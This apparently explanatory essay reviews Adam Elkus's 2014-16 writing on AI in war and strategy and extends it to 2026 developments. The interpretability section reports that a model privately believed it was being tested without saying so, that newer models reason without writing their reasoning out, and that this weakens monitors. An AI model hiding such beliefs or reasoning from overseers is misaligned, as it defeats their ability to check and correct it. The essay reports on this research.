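# Adam Elkus on artificial intelligence, war and strategy

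## Who Adam Elkus is and what the essays responded to

Adam Elkus is an American writer on strategy, the study of how states and armed groups get their way against opponents. From 2014 to 2016, Elkus wrote essays on artificial intelligence (AI) for *War on the Rocks*, a national security website; *Slate*, an online magazine; and *Small Wars Journal*, which covers insurgency and irregular war. Elkus often complained that both the people who feared AI and the people who promoted it knew little about how the programs worked or about the decades of research behind them, much of it funded by the Pentagon.

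Elkus came to the subject from foreign policy. New America's author page *Adam Elkus* lists a BA in diplomacy and world affairs from Occidental College and an MA in security studies from Georgetown University. He then did doctoral study at two universities. *Adam Elkus*, an undated profile on the security and technology site OODA Loop, lists him as a PhD student in American University's School of International Service. By March 2014, his author note at War on the Rocks listed George Mason University and a different field, computational social science, as did New America in 2016, so he was probably at American University first.

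Computational social scientists study societies by simulating them. They write many small programs, give each one rules for making decisions, and observe the patterns that emerge when the programs interact. Elkus was interested in simulating opponents that take each other into account when making decisions, which New America describes as "computational modeling of adversarial decision behavior with multi-agent system models." This training shows in the essays, where Elkus tends to ask what a program's designers rewarded it for and what happens when many such programs interact, while other defence writers of the time asked whether robots should be armed.

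While doing doctoral work, Elkus was also a technology research analyst at the firm Crucial Point, a columnist at War on the Rocks and an editor at *Red Team Journal* (a red team plays the enemy in order to test a plan). New America's *The 2015-16 Cybersecurity Fellows* (2016) lists Elkus as one of 24 people on a one-year fellowship at that think tank. Much of Elkus's other writing was not about AI. For OODA Loop, Elkus wrote about criminal insurgency in Mexico, online mobilisation during fighting in Gaza, and Millennium Challenge 2002, a controversial American war game held before the invasion of Iraq. On the blog Ribbonfarm, Elkus wrote about manipulation as a tool of conflict.

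The AI essays discussed here end in April 2016, before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed. Applying the essays to those models may be worthwhile, but it extends Elkus's reasoning rather than reporting Elkus's view.

### The debates of the time

Elkus joined a debate about military robots that had been running for some years. P.W. Singer, an American political scientist, published *Wired for War* in 2009, when the United States was already using armed drones and bomb-disposal robots, and defence analysts had since disputed whether intelligent machines were taking over war. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence: War's New Grammar*, Elkus (2014) argued that analysts were too focused on the morality and legality of robots and took their picture of AI from films and television. In his view, hardly anyone was discussing how armed forces could use software without a robot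 body to plan, sift intelligence and control swarms of aircraft.

A separate alarm began among the general public the same year. In the spring of 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published an essay on the benefits and dangers of AI, which, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, set off arguments about whether robots would enslave people. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned on Twitter that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Defense One's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) explained to defence readers that Musk had in mind *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the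 demon". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that he also said there that governments should start to regulate AI, and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what might come. In January 2015 Hawking, Musk and dozens of AI experts signed a much calmer open letter calling for research into keeping AI safe and under control.

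Musk's critics objected for different reasons. Some thought the danger too distant to worry about, and others doubted that AI could get out of control; the AI researcher Roger Schank rejected Musk's fears outright. Emerj's *Elon Musk's Fears of Artificial Intelligence* places Elkus slightly apart from them, as someone who thought that talk of demons didn't help people understand where the technology was going. He was objecting to how Musk spoke, and he could be right about that whether or not the danger is real.

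The third occasion for the essays came from the Pentagon. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, described teams of people and machines as the centre of a new "offset strategy", a plan to cancel out a rival's military strengths with technology the rival cannot easily match. American planners had used nuclear weapons this way against the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s, so Work's was the third such strategy. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a press note from a Washington defence think tank, Scharre (2015) used the idea's other name, "centaur warfighting", and explained that it was meant to combine what people do well with what machines do well. The word "centaur" came from a form of chess in which a human and a computer play as one side.

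### The essays in order

Elkus set out the main arguments in five essays:

- 6 March 2014, War on the Rocks. In "War's New Grammar" Elkus urged strategists to study computation itself, and to stop treating AI as a matter of robots.
- Autumn 2014, *Slate*. Elkus attacked Musk's demon remark as a "technopanic", a public alarm out of proportion to the evidence, which would leave ordinary users more helpless in front of their machines.
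- Probably November 2015, War on the Rocks. *Man, the Machine, and War* dealt with Work's centaurs and with the old military problem of fragile people running complicated systems.
- 1 December 2015, Small Wars Journal. Elkus (2015), in *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis*, used Cold War research on chess, go and rational choice to show that worries about machine decision-making have a long past.
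- 20 April 2016, *Slate*. *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which New America also lists under the title *How to Be Good*, put the question of whose values a machine should follow.

Two of these dates need explanation. A blog reposted part of the Musk essay on 16 November 2014 as *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014), and the text mentions how close Musk's remarks fell to Halloween, so Elkus wrote it within a window of about three weeks. Elkus begins the centaur essay, in a copy that another blog posted in 2017, by saying that Work had "recently announced" the new strategy. Work gave the speech on the weekend before 9 November 2015.

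Elkus wrote three of the five essays in reply to Musk, Work and, in 2016, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Responding to particular sentences makes these essays lively but also limits them. An argument that refutes Musk's metaphor may not apply to the more careful case in the book Musk had been reading.

### What the terms mean

Elkus takes the word *agent* from the field's standard textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig. In Elkus's summary, an agent is a program that senses its environment and responds to it, making the best decision it can given a performance measure and its beliefs about the alternatives. In the textbook, anything that senses and acts is an agent, even a thermostat, and a *rational* agent is one that picks the action it expects to score best, given what it has sensed so far and what its designers built in. Elkus combines the two definitions, which does little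 harm as long as "best" means only "best on this measure".

In spam filtering, one of Elkus's examples, the program's decisions depend on how its designers score the results. Suppose a filter estimates the probability *p* that a message is spam, then delivers or blocks it. Its designers set a penalty of 1 point for each piece of spam it delivers and 20 points for each genuine message it blocks. The average penalty is *p* for delivering and 20(1 − *p*) for blocking, so blocking is the better choice only when *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%. The filter therefore delivers a message that is 90% likely to be spam. If the designers make both penalties 1 point, the threshold falls to 50% and the filter blocks that same message, even though it is no better at recognizing spam.

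On this definition, a robot is an agent with a body, and Elkus points out that an agent needs a body only when its goal requires it to touch something. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can list nearby burger restaurants without a body. Elkus thought most useful agents would not have one either, in war as elsewhere, and his objection to the robot debate follows from that.

*Symbolic AI* is a way of building such programs in which the programmer writes down facts and rules as symbols, and the machine reasons by applying the rules. Elkus gives an example in *Slate* using Future Tense, the blog that ran his essay. The program stores the fact that Future Tense is a blog about technology and society, and the rule that you should read it whenever a new post appears. When told that a post has appeared, the program concludes that you should read it. Programs of this type that held a specialist's knowledge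 were called expert systems, and design teams painstakingly turned what the specialist knew into rules. The philosopher John Haugeland later called the whole approach "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, such as thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or genuine, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them well.

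In the March 2014 essay, Elkus uses *strong AI* to mean the search for ways to reproduce human-like thought in a machine, and gives symbolic AI as its prime example. *Weak AI* is the effort to get computers to do tasks that people can do, by whatever means work. Elkus adds that very few AI researchers worry about whether an algorithm works the way human thought does, and that academic computer scientists often avoid strong AI. Elkus also borrows the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's joke that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim.

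The philosopher John Searle introduced the two terms in the 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, but he meant something else by them. He used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine running the right program literally has a mind and understands things, and "weak AI" for the modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle attacked the strong claim with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

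Elkus sorts researchers by what they are trying to build, while Searle's distinction concerns whether the result has a mind. A laboratory that copies human reasoning step by step has a strong AI project in Elkus's sense, even if everyone in it agrees with Searle that the program understands nothing. If Searle is wrong, an engineer who cares only about sales might build a mind without meaning to.

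The 2014 pairing of symbolic AI with copying the mind, and of machine learning with practical work, also has a historical problem. People with no interest in copying the mind used symbolic methods too. In the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a rule-based expert system, for the purely commercial purpose of working out which parts each customer's computer order needed. Deep learning, a form of machine learning, doesn't fit the pairing neatly either. Elkus notes that it draws on neuroscience, and that Google was paying for it in order to get jobs done. The method a team uses is a poor guide to what the team wants. The pairing also fits badly with Elkus's own 2016 account of expert systems, which describes them as the leading AI of their day and a product of practical design work.

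Superintelligence belongs on neither side of Elkus's line, because Bostrom defines it by performance alone, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human beings in virtually every field that matters, whether or not it thinks as people do. Defense One adds the expectation, common among theorists of the subject, that an AI able to make itself smarter would quickly pass human intelligence. That is a forecast of how superintelligence might come about, and a person can reject it and still accept the concept. Elkus's point that few researchers were pursuing strong AI was a fair answer to readers who expected the androids of *Battlestar Galactica*, but it does not answer Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. Engineers who want only to get tasks done might still build what Bostrom describes by making their systems better at more and more tasks.

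*Value alignment* means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva credits Russell with the term and attributes the difficulty to the performance measure. Somebody has to specify what the machine should maximise, and the machine may then pursue that at the expense of everything left out. For example, the spam filter's designers set no penalty for delay, so if it could also hold every doubtful message for a month, doing so would not lower its score. Russell says the worry is about machines that make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions with a high expected score on a function that people have specified, and not about "spooky emergent consciousness". His problem is thus about agents in the textbook sense, which Elkus had recommended to strategists two years before his *Slate* essay on values. In that essay, Elkus objects to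 the word "human" in Russell's phrase "provably aligned with human values", because any values put into a machine will be those of some people and not of others.

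## How to reason about machines that make decisions

In December 2015, Elkus published a long essay in *Small Wars Journal* for officials who would soon rely on software for decisions their staff used to make. People who depend on a program need to predict what it will do, but programs reach decisions quite differently from people, and few users can follow the code.

Elkus argues that people get round this by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. They predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone playing chess against a computer doesn't need to know how its circuits work. She assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects it to take her queen if she leaves it undefended. She also assumes that the computer is rational. If it picked its moves at random, she couldn't predict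 them from its supposed beliefs and desires.

Researchers don't agree on what "rational" means. Some apply the word to a choice and others to the process that led to it. It can also mean that the result matched the chooser's preferences or, in biology, that it improved an animal's fitness. A decision can be rational in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose an air defence officer has three minutes to identify an approaching aircraft. She checks its course, its height and the list of scheduled flights, and decides that it is hostile, but the list is out of date and the aircraft is an airliner. Her process may have been the best one available in three minutes, but the result is a disaster. An officer who tossed a coin and let the airliner pass would have got a good result from a bad process.

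No program can examine every option, so it has to search some possibilities and ignore others. How well that works depends on whether the world resembles the one its designers had in mind. Elkus therefore tells officials to ask a system's designers what they assumed about its surroundings, and how the program handles those surroundings, before trusting its answers.

Elkus's everyday evidence for the intentional stance is poor. He offers the complaint "the computer won't work" as a sign that we treat a laptop like a worker on strike, but that is a figure of speech, and nobody uses it to predict what the laptop will do next. The chess player does predict from goals, and cases like hers are enough for the argument. A more serious weakness is that the advice to officials assumes the builders know the answers, but in machine learning, designers don't write the rules the program ends up following.

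### Chess, go and the Cold War

Elkus uses Cold War research to show that "rational" has had several meanings. American officials wanted to know how leaders would decide in a nuclear crisis, but nobody could test this by experiment. Past crises offered some guidance, but much of what researchers then believed about them was wrong. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, worked from history, psychology and mathematical thought experiments. Other researchers gave people contrived decisions to make in laboratories and formed a different picture of rational behaviour.

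Many researchers turned to games. One was Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, who held that people and computers could be understood only through *procedural rationality*. This means judging a decision by how someone reached it, given limited time and information, as well as by its result. Computers of the time were slow, so their users had to choose which calculations were worth making, and research on air defence was drawing attention to similar limits in people.

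A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁸ sequences, or about 2 trillion. Experts instead use learned rules of thumb to pick out a few moves worth considering. With three candidates at each turn, the same look-ahead takes only 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences. A program that copies this shortcut plays well as long as its rules of thumb suit the position.

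A go player often has around 250 moves to choose from, and programmers found it hard to write good rules of thumb for choosing between them. The go programs that Elkus describes use *Monte Carlo tree search*. In its basic form, the program tries a move, plays out the rest of the game many times, largely at random, and counts the wins. It must divide its trials between moves that have done well so far (exploitation) and moves it has rarely tried (exploration). Elkus compares this to looking for the highest point in a mountain range, where you can follow a path you know goes up or try a new one.

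A common rule for striking the balance gives each move the score *w*/*n* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*), where the move has won *w* of its *n* trials and *N* is the total number of trials across all moves. The first term is the move's win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves with few trials. If move A has won 60 of 100 trials and move B has won 2 of 4, A scores about 0.90 and B about 2.02, so the program tries B next despite its worse record. If B keeps winning half its games, the program returns to A once B has had nearly 60 trials.

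An official would want to know which method a system used, because the methods fail differently. A program with bad rules of thumb never examines the winning move, while a program that runs too few trials may examine it and reject it too early. Elkus draws the contrast between chess and go too sharply. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like how a grandmaster plays. In March 2016, three months after the essay, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol by combining tree search with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering, in effect acquiring the rules of thumb that programmers had failed to write.

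Elkus also doubts how far games can stand in for the real world, because players in a game already know the rules and conventions. Deep Blue couldn't have played poker or backgammon. The history supports the claim that designers have built different ideas of rationality into machines. It is less certain that an official who knows which idea was built into a machine can predict what the machine will do. Elkus cites Simon and his colleague Allen Newell for the view that nobody really knows what a complex program will do until it runs.

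### Random patrols in Los Angeles

The essay's best practical example is a program that scheduled police patrols against fare evasion on public transport in Los Angeles. The Teamcore group at the University of Southern California developed it with local law enforcement agencies. The program did planning that had been a core police job, and its schedules could still work despite routine interruptions. It also chose patrols at random, which people do badly because they fall into patterns. It set the odds using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

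As an invented example, suppose a fare evader gains 4 points at station A or 2 points at station B if no patrol is there, and nothing if a patrol catches him. The police have one patrol. If they send it to A with probability *p* and otherwise to B, the evader can expect 4(1 − *p*) points at A and 2*p* at B.

| Share of days the patrol is at A | Expected gain at A | Expected gain at B | Evader's best result |
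|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-thirds | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The police do best when the two stations are equally attractive to the evader. Setting 4(1 − *p*) equal to 2*p* gives *p* = 2/3, and the evader can then expect 4/3 at either station. Guarding the more valuable station every day is no better than choosing between them by coin toss, since the evader can expect 2 either way.

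The police have to patrol unpredictably as well as divide their days correctly between the stations. If they go to A, A and B in a fixed rotation, they still spend two-thirds of their days at A, but an evader who spots the pattern can go to the empty station each time. He collects 2, 2 and 4 points over three days, an average of 8/3, which is twice his average under the random schedule.

This schedule also depends on an idea of the evader's rationality, since it guards against someone who studies the police and picks the best response. If the evader lives beside station A and never goes anywhere else, a patrol at A every day would reduce his gain to zero, while the random schedule still leaves him 4/3. An official following Elkus's advice would ask how clever evaders are assumed to be, and where the 4 and the 2 came from. A police force more worried about assaults than unpaid fares would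 enter different numbers and get a different schedule.

### Blaming the software or the office behind it

Whoever runs the system chooses those numbers, and Elkus had argued earlier in 2015 that critics of algorithms should direct their anger at the people in charge. He made the argument in a *Slate* essay, which The Living Library's *You Can’t Handle the (Algorithmic) Truth* reprints in part. Critics at the time complained that algorithms ended people's disability benefits, revoked their driving licences, learned from flawed data and separated decision-makers from the consequences. Elkus saw these as the old complaints about impersonal government and corporate bureaucracy, and called the software "the mere mechanical instrument of the system's will". He argued that critics who treated the software as mysterious had given up on fighting the ideas behind it, and added that code is much easier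 to rewrite than an institution.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Algorithms And Accountability Of Those Who Deploy Them* (2015). She agreed that the fault lies with the people who trust an algorithm and act automatically on its output, and said she had never met anyone in the field who thought otherwise. But she rejected the idea that nothing had changed, because algorithms gave bureaucrats an opaque, intimidating tool that looked objective when it wasn't, often so that they could punish and reward people without taking responsibility. School systems rated teachers with a statistical model that the teachers couldn't understand or question. Judges who used risk models in sentencing could point to the model if anyone held them responsible.

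A reader commenting on O'Neil's post on mathbabe described a smaller case. A man with diabetes claimed for the same medicines every month, and about once a year his insurer's staff told him that the computer had rejected the claim. When he asked for a name and whether he could copy his appeal to the insurance commissioner, they found that he was entitled to the money. The reader suspected that the company rejected valid claims on purpose, expecting some customers to give up. The anecdote doesn't prove this, but it shows a difficulty in Elkus's advice. The man can't take aim at the bureaucracy until he knows whether somebody there chose to reject his claim, and the staff avoid telling him by blaming the computer.

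Elkus did write that transparency was the real issue, so he and O'Neil were closer than their tone suggests. They differed on whether opening up the software distracts from reforming the institution or is part of that reform. An essay at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, gives a good reason to think it is part of the reform. A program that screens families for child abuse can wrongly suspect a harmless family or miss a child in danger, and its builders can't train it without deciding how many errors of one kind they will accept to avoid one of the other. The designers of the spam filter in the previous section made the same sort of choice when they set the penalties at 20 to 1. A caseworker might never put a number on this tradeoff, but once the number is in the software it works as a policy, and people outside the agency can't dispute it unless they can see it.

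Later writers kept Elkus's comparison of algorithms to bureaucracies but often drew O'Neil's conclusion. Real Life's *rule by nobody* treats the likeness as a reason to distrust algorithms more, because bureaucracies also tend to become opaque and unaccountable. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) observes that scholars had used the analogy to diagnose faults in algorithmic decision-making. Elkus's remark that programs are easy to rewrite fits some programs better than others. Anyone with access can change a 4 to a 3 in the patrol schedule, but a system that learned its rules from examples has no single line to correct.

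### Can a machine create anything?

Elkus ends the *Small Wars Journal* essay by defending John Boyd, the American fighter pilot and strategist who ranked people and ideas ahead of machines. Elkus writes that "creativity, innovation, and novelty cannot be programmed." They have to come from contact with a complex world, experiment and repeated failure, and "humans are still far better at this than computers."

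In mathematics that comparison is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems whose perfect answer takes too long to find, so people settle for a good one. One such problem is splitting the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can do it.

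In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, sent about the proof. She had worked towards one for as long as he had known her. She found that it rested on a code (a scheme for representing information) that was built recursively and was unlike any that specialists knew. She called it "alien craziness". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The same release contained a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from earlier records. It also settled a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

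Human researchers were not far behind on unique games. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists had heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. But Moshkovitz's description makes it hard to argue that the model had merely combined the field's existing work. The proof was not a one-off, either. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, six weeks later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. That proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

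Elkus was probably right that novelty arises through experiment and repeated failure, but machines can produce it that way too. No programmer wrote the strange new code into OpenAI's model. Developers train such models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which is a kind of experiment and repeated failure.

Simon was interested in two ways of judging a decision, by its result and by the reasoning behind it, and the Unique Games proof also separates them. The result is sound, because Lean checked it, but Aaronson wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. Elkus takes up the historian Donald MacKenzie's question of how we know that the computers we depend on are dependable. For a theorem, we can use a proof checker, but nobody has a checker of that kind for a police schedule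 or a war plan.

Elkus's claim holds up better on work whose answers are harder to check. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, including the two that led Epoch's general index of ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Elkus thought creativity needed repeated failure, which is nearly the opposite of relying on a first attempt.

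Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November tests, and people's remaining lead over it is too small to call "far better". The gap seems to depend on the kind of task. A conjecture specifies exactly what to prove, whereas someone planning research has to decide which question is worth asking and may not find out for months whether they chose well. Strategy is more like planning research, so Boyd's ranking may still be sound advice for strategists, though for a narrower reason than the one Elkus gave.

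### Looking inside the machine

Elkus thought that only a program's designer would probably fully understand how it worked, and that even the designer would fall back on the intentional stance to predict it. This overestimates how well designers understand the large models of 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic long aimed to understand such models completely, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

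Researchers have had more success with translating a model's internal activity into words. While a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called *activations*, which mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model. One learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

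Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description can read well and still mislead. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text on models in use, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

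The alternative is to read what a model writes as it works through a problem, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Elkus's point about designers still holds, though researchers now have evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. When they conclude that a model "believed" it was being tested, they are still taking the intentional stance. Such a belief also complicates Newell and Simon's rule that you find out what a program does by running it, because an official who tries out a system before relying on it may learn only how it behaves when it detects a test.

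## AI in war, arms races and autonomous weapons

"War's New Grammar", which Elkus published nearly two years before the *Small Wars Journal* essay, raised the problem of trusting programs that few people understand. Its main example of military AI without a robot body is the "robot general", an idea from the American army officer Anthony Cruz. This program would sift raw intelligence, recommend plans to a human commander and steer swarms of drones, since one person can control only a few at a time.

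Elkus doubted that the commander would really be in charge. If an officer approves the program's recommended target without knowing how the program chose it, the officer still pulls the trigger, but Elkus asked whether the human or the machine is the "autonomous" one. In March 2003, for example, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an enemy missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both of its crew.

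Lack of understanding can't be the whole problem, though. Commanders also rely on intelligence officers whose minds they can't inspect, because they know each officer's record and can ask for reasons. A commander could rely on a program in much the same way if she knew when it tended to be wrong, but the Patriot crew didn't know this about their system. The intentional stance is little help here because it predicts what a program will do when it works, not how it will fail.

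Speed makes it harder to check targets. In August 2026, Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* reported that the US military had boasted of using AI tools to dramatically increase the pace of its strikes in Iran. If ten officers each spent twelve hours a day checking proposed targets, they would have 72 minutes for each target at 100 targets a day but only about seven minutes at 1,000, even though a human would approve every strike in both cases.

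Elkus also warned that an enemy could mislead a machine without hacking it. The security researcher Fiona Higgins had argued that an adversary can teach some robots because they learn from their surroundings. If a drone learns which roads supply convoys use, for instance, the enemy can drive empty lorries down one road for a month and then send the real convoy down another. A harmless example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016. Freezing a program before deployment prevents this, but an attacker may already have tampered with its training examples. *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes TrojAI, an American intelligence project to detect such tampering, and warns that the threat grows with the volume of training data.

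### The credit assignment problem

Programs can also interfere with one another. Elkus imagines a Pentagon system that performs badly because each of its parts, perhaps built to suit a different service, maximises its own score at the expense of the whole. He also cites Lynne Parker, a specialist in teams of robots, who says that methods that work for teaching one robot do not work for groups. One reason is that the other robots around each robot are still learning too, so what it has learned may no longer be true once they change.

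Elkus complained in a 2014 essay that nobody writing about future war discussed the *credit assignment problem*, working out how much each member of a team contributed to the result. The essay doesn't explain the problem, so this example is invented. Two drones search an area and find 10 targets between them. The first drone alone would have found 5, and the second alone would have found 8. The first therefore adds 2 targets, the second adds 5, and both find the other 3.

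| What the designers reward | First drone's score | Second drone's score |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the team finds | 10 | 10 |
| Targets the drone finds itself | 5 | 8 |
| Targets the team would lose without the drone | 2 | 5 |

Rewarding drones for their team's total can train one of them to avoid a good choice. Suppose the first drone tries a better route and finds one extra target, but the second drone misses three targets that only the second could have found. The total falls from 10 to 8, so the first drone's program treats the better route as a mistake. Rewarding each drone for its own finds avoids this, but then a drone also earns points for targets its partner has covered, so the reward does little to make it search elsewhere.

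The score in the bottom row of the table avoids both faults. Each drone's score is *G* − *G*₋ᵢ, where *G* is the team's total and *G*₋ᵢ is what the total would have been without drone *i*. On the bad day the first drone's score rises from 2 to 3, because the team finds 8 and would have found 5 without it. Designers can find *G*₋ᵢ in a simulation by rerunning it without the drone, but it is hard to know in a real battle, which can't be rerun.

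A planner can misread even a correct score. If two drones find exactly the same 10 targets, each scores zero, because the team would still find all 10 without it. A planner who thought the zeros meant both drones were useless, and grounded them, would find no targets. In war, that overlap may be worth having in case the enemy shoots one drone down. Elkus was right that this is a matter for commanders as well as programmers, because someone has to decide how much overlap the mission needs.

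### How the offset strategy was meant to work

In November 2015, Robert Work made teams of people and machines the centre of American defence planning, and Elkus examined the programme in his centaur essay for War on the Rocks. He describes the offset strategy as a "competitive strategy". A state in a long peacetime rivalry looks for areas where it is strong and its rival is weak, then competes there. Elkus traces the idea to the business theorist Michael Porter, through the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall. That order is doubtful, since Marshall set out his own framework in 1972, eight years before Porter's *Competitive Strategy* appeared.

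In the 1970s American planners feared that a surprise attack by the Soviet army would leave NATO no good response except tactical nuclear weapons. Precision weapons and better surveillance offered another way to stop the attack, and were also meant to convince Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. Such a strategy works when the rival must spend more to restore the military balance than its opponent spent to upset it. Critics at the time feared that faster, more automated combat would escape human control, the same worry later raised about Work's plan.

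Work's version was supposed to help people cope with modern combat, in which, as Elkus puts it, limited and fragile humans run complex systems that leave little room for error. Elkus ruled out full automation because of the "irony of automation". When designers automate the easy parts of a job, they leave people with the hard parts and less practice at them. The alternative goes back to the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 proposed a "man–computer symbiosis". People would set the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. One of Licklider's examples was planning a battle.

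### The obstacles, ten years on

Elkus expected both the humans and the programs to cause the first difficulties in human-machine teams, and wrote of putting "naturally stupid humans" together with narrow and often brittle programs. A brittle program does well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly in new ones. Programs in 2026 are no longer narrow, since a single model can write software and prove theorems. Brittleness is harder to rule out in war than in an office, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which a system fails and create them.

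The human side of the problem has become harder than Elkus expected. Work took his metaphor from centaur chess, in which the computer searched and the human supplied judgement. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. A team does better than the machine alone only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

If a program correctly identifies aircraft as hostile or friendly 90% of the time, an officer does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. They disagree in the other 26%, with the program right in 18% of all cases and the officer in 8%. If the officer settles a share *q* of these disagreements correctly, the team is right in 72% + 26% × *q* of all cases. The team is more accurate than the program alone only when *q* is above 18/26, or about 69%. If the officer settles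 disagreements by tossing a coin, the team is right 85% of the time, and the Pentagon would get more accurate identifications from the program alone.

People often fall short of that threshold. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the machine was. As models improve, the machine will probably be the stronger partner in more military tasks. Elkus recognised that each half of a successful team must learn how the other "thinks", but the essay doesn't consider that the human half might make the result worse.

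Elkus also thought that bureaucratic inertia could defeat the plan. Scharre (2014), in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, had already described such inertia in the US Army and Air Force, which flew nearly identical drones in different ways. The Air Force operated its drones from the United States but had officers fly them with joysticks, and it resisted letting one person control several aircraft. In 2010 the defence secretary directed nearly $50 million to that technology, and the Air Force did not comply. The Army readily accepted the technology but sent its drone crews overseas, although an internal study had found remote operation more efficient. Scharre argued that each service resisted the change that threatened its self-image, because Air Force leaders see themselves as pilots and soldiers see themselves as people who deploy to war.

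The strikes in Iran show that inertia did not stop the military from adopting AI, but they still fit Scharre's explanation fairly well. Software that helps a staff choose targets faster lets officers do more of what they already do, without threatening anyone's idea of what an officer is. A better test of the explanation would be whether the Air Force gives up piloted fighters.

The obstacle that most harmed the plan as an offset was that rivals could buy the technology. Elkus pointed out that the military needed much the same technology as commercial AI and robotics firms, so the United States no longer had a monopoly on the expertise. The Washington think tank CNAS, introducing an interview with its senior fellow Daniel Remler, notes that people still see the United States as ahead of China at the frontier of AI. But the best Chinese models are only some months behind, whereas stealth aircraft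 gave the Americans a lead of decades. The Chinese developers also let anyone download these models.

Washington doesn't fully control American AI either. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman point out in an essay reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build. Beijing can direct investment in a way Washington cannot. American officials can make it harder for China to catch up, chiefly through export controls. But a company may object to what the armed forces want to do with its model, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

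### Is there an arms race?

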